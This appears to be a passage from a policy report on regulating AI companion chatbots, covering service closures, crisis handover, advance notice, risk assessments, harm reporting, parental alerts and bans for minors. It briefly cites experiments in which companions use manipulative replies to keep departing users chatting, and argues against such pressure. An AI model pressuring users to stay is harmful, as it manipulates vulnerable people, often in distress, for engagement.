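The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans, compulsory time limits and age checks for every user. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that such measures failed on social media and cut children off from the benefits of the technology. Ambrose would rather give parents better controls and let them mark a device once as a child's, so that apps can recognise a young user, but also supports rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide.

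The two organisations disagree mostly about who should decide. The Jed Foundation would decide for every family, while Ambrose would leave it to parents. Parental controls work well for a child whose parents are attentive and have time to use them, but they do little for a teenager who turned to a companion because nobody at home was listening. California's law compromises by applying strict settings unless a parent changes them.

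*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording in chatbot laws that would exempt some of their main products. Such exemptions matter because most adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes mainly use ChatGPT or Gemini. JCOTS concludes that it makes no sense for policy to separate companions from other chatbots used for companionship. New York's 2025 law exempts systems that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives companies a reason to describe their chatbots that way.

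Companies could also make voluntary promises, but JCOTS found that such promises were largely ineffective on social media. GPT-4o's users could do nothing when OpenAI fell short of its promise to announce personality changes in advance.

### Is closing a companion like abandoning a patient?

American courts can hold a therapist liable for *abandonment* if the therapist stops treating someone who still needs care, without reasonable notice or a chance to find another therapist. This idea fits closures better than the abrupt refusals Ni and Yang used it to criticise, because a refusal usually leaves the user free to keep talking.

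Two parts of the therapist's duty apply well to companies. A company should warn users before the relationship ends, and it should not knowingly leave someone alone in the middle of a crisis. Both apply whether or not the companion's sympathy is real, because the user's distress is real.

The comparison with therapists fails when it comes to referrals. A therapist can refer a patient to another therapist, who will do much the same job. If a company that is shutting down sends its users to another companion, they may only become dependent on that one instead, and it may disappoint them anyway. A helpline or peer group would often be a better referral, though neither replaces a character that remembers two years of conversations.

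A therapist agrees to treat each patient and learns their history, while a companion company accepts almost anyone with an email address. A therapist with 30 patients can discuss the ending with each of them, but a company with 200,000 users can't, and it usually doesn't know which of them have nobody else.

A broad duty not to abandon users could also do harm. A company that earns more when users stay might cite the duty to justify pleading with them to stay when they say goodbye, or keeping a harmful model running because people love it. The duty should therefore cover how a company ends a relationship, without obliging it to continue one.

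Lawmakers could write such a duty in general terms or set specific rules. CalMatters (2026) reports that earlier drafts of SB 1119 would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages. The final law has neither provision. A general duty might have covered a badly handled closure that lawmakers had not anticipated. But a company planning an ending needs to know whether two weeks' notice is enough, which a specific rule can make clear.

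### Seven duties and the evidence for them

The grades below show the basis for each duty. *Direct evidence* comes from studies of people using AI companions or similar systems. *Analogy* means that a similar measure helps in another setting, such as a crisis line. *Precaution* means that nobody has tested the duty, but the possible harm is serious enough to justify imposing it. No study has shown that any of the seven duties prevents suicides.

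| Duty | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis handover | Analogy with crisis lines and safe messaging | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| No pressure at goodbye | Direct evidence that pressure keeps people talking | Less time spent in the app |
| Advance notice | Direct evidence that warning reduces feelings of loss | Running a service the company wants to close |
| Transition support | Weak direct evidence, on loneliness | Running two versions and protecting exported chats |
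| Risk assessment before updates | Weak direct evidence on what to check, and precaution on whether checking helps | Slower releases, including safety fixes |
| Reporting of harm | Precaution | Staff time and figures that people can easily misread |
| Access for researchers | Precaution | Risk of exposing intimate conversations |

The rule against pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye has the strongest case, because experiments have shown that manipulative replies keep people chatting longer. Removing these replies would take little from companies and nothing from users. Lawmakers should apply the rule to adults as well as minors.

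China's ban on continuing the conversation after a user asks to leave could, on a strict reading, prevent a companion from asking a departing user about suicide. The rule should include an exception that allows the question once, if there is reason for concern.

Several states already require **crisis handover** by law, but a company can often comply by showing a phone number. The Jed Foundation wants a "warm hand-off", in which the system connects the person to a crisis service. It also criticises platforms for shutting people out once warning signs appear. A good rule would require the companion to keep talking until the user has reached someone or has clearly chosen not to.

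Companies should need stronger evidence that a user is planning suicide before responding in ways that could do more harm if they are wrong. Even a good detector will raise many false alarms, because suicidal planning is rare. An unnecessary helpline number is a minor annoyance, but an unnecessary call to a relative reveals something private and may frighten both the relative and the user. China requires companies to contact someone even when the user is an adult. That could be dangerous for a woman whose emergency contact is the husband she is trying to leave.

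The Jed Foundation also asks for short, caring messages 24 to 72 hours after a crisis. The evidence for these messages is mixed, and it comes from messages sent by people rather than AI. New laws may also limit them. In New York, a minor's companion couldn't mention the crisis after 12 hours, and in California, notifications from a minor's companion would be off by default. A staff member could probably still send an email that asks how the person is without repeating anything they said.

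Companies should be required to give **advance notice** before they close a service or change a companion's personality or memory. Thirty days seems a reasonable minimum, but that figure is a guess. Urgent safety fixes should be exempt, as long as the company explains them straight afterwards.

A company that can't pay for its servers can't give 30 days' notice. Lawmakers could require companion services to keep a month's running costs in reserve. The requirement should apply only above a certain number of users, because it would be a burden for a young company.

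**Transition support** should begin with a copy of the user's conversations, which is probably the cheapest help to provide. California's general privacy law already lets people request their data from many companies, but a company can take 45 days to answer, and Soulmate's users had only a week's notice. Users should be able to download their chats before the service closes, with a warning that anyone with access to the device may be able to read them.

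Keeping an old model available costs more and isn't always wise, so it should be compulsory only where the company can afford it and the old version is safe.

**Risk assessments before updates** will be compulsory in California from July 2027 for chatbots that children can use. The law defines the harms to assess as those "caused by the child's use" of the chatbot, so a company could check how a new model talks to children but ignore how they will feel about losing the old one. The law also measures emotional harm by its effect on a "reasonable child", which may leave out children who are unusually lonely or attached. Lawmakers should name the loss of a companion as a possible harm and ask companies to score it on the four risk factors from Do and colleagues' study.

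Assessments can delay a safety fix, and California's law has no express exception for emergencies. If a new model turns out to be dangerous, a company could probably restore the old one quickly, because the old model would already have an assessment. But if the fix is substantially new, the company might have to wait to assess it before releasing it. The law should let the company release the fix first and finish the assessment within two weeks.

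### Harm reports that researchers can use

From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. These counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts, and one app recognises 900 of them while the other recognises 200. If each app makes one referral per user it recognises, the better app will have more than four times as many referrals and may look more dangerous.

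Companies should also report how many people use the service, how often their detector misses a crisis or raises a false alarm, and what users do after a referral. The Jed Foundation asks for similar figures, such as how often users reached a helpline or made a safety plan. California would have to amend SB 243 first, because the law limits the reports to the information it lists.

Audits will help somewhat, but not soon. California's first child-safety audits are due by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most apps made mainly for companionship. The public will see only a summary of each audit. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

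None of this allows independent researchers to find out what happens to people after an update. To do that, they mainly need daily counts. A company could report how many users its detector flagged for signs of suicidal planning on each of the 90 days before and after an update, separately for adults and minors. Researchers could analyse these figures without reading anyone's chats. If they needed to check the detector's accuracy, a few could read a sample of chats in a secure room after the company had removed names and places.

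Even counts can reveal something about the people in a very small group, so the company should combine small groups. The company will have a reason to dislike bad results, so it shouldn't choose which researchers get access or be able to stop them from publishing. JCOTS found little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population, partly because the technology is new. Access to these records would help researchers find out whether it does.

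### Should a companion alert a parent?

A parent who knows that a child is suicidal can stay with them, remove dangerous things and call for help. An AI companion can do none of this. The parent may also need to be alerted quickly, since the Norwegian study suggests that the danger can arise within hours of a conflict. Some teenagers also tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else.

But the teenager may have just quarrelled with the parent who would receive the alert, since family problems are common before suicides at this age. A 15-year-old might shout at his father about his phone, then go to his room and tell his companion that he wants to die. If the father gets a message ten minutes later, he might come in and sit with his son. He might also see it as an attempt to win the argument, or take the phone away. An alert could also reveal a relationship or sexual orientation that the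 teenager had good reason to hide.

Alerts may change what teenagers tell their companions. A girl who expects her parents to find out may stop mentioning suicide to the companion and not tell anyone else either. No study has measured how often alerts help or harm, so the case for them and much of the case against them are precautionary.

Under California's law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat must alert a linked parent, give the child a direct route to a crisis line, or do both. It may alert the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. A company can therefore comply without ever alerting a parent during a crisis.

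Once the company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. This part of the law omits the exception for children who might be in danger at home, and lawmakers should add it.

The exception is also difficult to apply. A company knows only what the teenager has told it, so a boy who has never mentioned that his father hits him looks the same to the company as one with a gentle father. Asking would be safer. When a teenager first links an account to a parent's, the app could invite them to choose another trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. In a crisis, the companion could ask, "Is it safe for your parents to know about this tonight?" If the answer is no, the companion should help the teenager reach the other adult and a crisis line.

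If the danger seems imminent and there is no sign that home is unsafe, an alert to the parent is probably justified. A trained person should check the conversation first if that takes only a few minutes. The message should tell the parent what to do without repeating what the child wrote:

"Your son may be thinking about suicide tonight. Please stay with him and listen, and leave any argument for later. Let him keep a way to reach people he trusts. Either of you can call or text 988 now."

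That message gives the father a better chance of responding well than a transcript would. Companies could fairly easily test whether it works by sending different wordings to different families at random and asking both parent and child a week later what happened, with help available for anyone still in danger.

### Should companies cut minors off?

A ban on AI companions for minors protects teenagers from sexual role-play, flattery and bad advice if the age checks work and the teenagers don't move to a worse app. In tests with fictional teenagers, chatbots gave enough bad advice to make a ban a serious option.

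Banning AI companions for teenagers also ends the relationships of those who already have one. Whatever the company does, a ban scores high on two of the four risk factors, because it takes the companion away and affects children. The company can still control the other two by giving proper notice and practical support. If lawmakers order a ban without requiring either, they cause the kind of disruption they should be trying to prevent.

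This has already happened in China, where companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Some adults, including Qwen users, also lost their companions because of the wider rules against encouraging dependence. China has the clearest requirement that companies give notice of closures, but some of the most abrupt closures have happened there.

This may happen next in New York, where companies have about nine weeks between the governor's signature and 1 January to change how their chatbots treat minors. They don't have to tell teenagers about the changes in advance. A girl could talk to an affectionate character on New Year's Eve and find the next morning that it no longer acknowledges knowing her. Her school would probably be closed for the holidays, so she might not see a counsellor for days. California's rules could have a similar effect in July 2027, when companions that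 children have used for months may lose their memories by default.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by treating new and existing users differently. Companies should immediately remove the most dangerous features for every minor, including sexual role-play and anything that encourages secrecy or self-harm, and stop opening new companion accounts for minors. Teenagers who already have a companion could keep a safer version for about two months, with a clear end date, a copy of their conversations and help finding a person to talk to. Two months is a guess, and some teenagers would spend that time using a product that isn't good for them.

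A gradual start would also let researchers study the ban. A state could apply it to under-16s in January and to 16- and 17-year-olds in April. From January to March, they could compare 15-year-olds who had lost their companions with 16-year-olds who still had them. If signs of crisis rose among the younger group, the state could change the plan before April.
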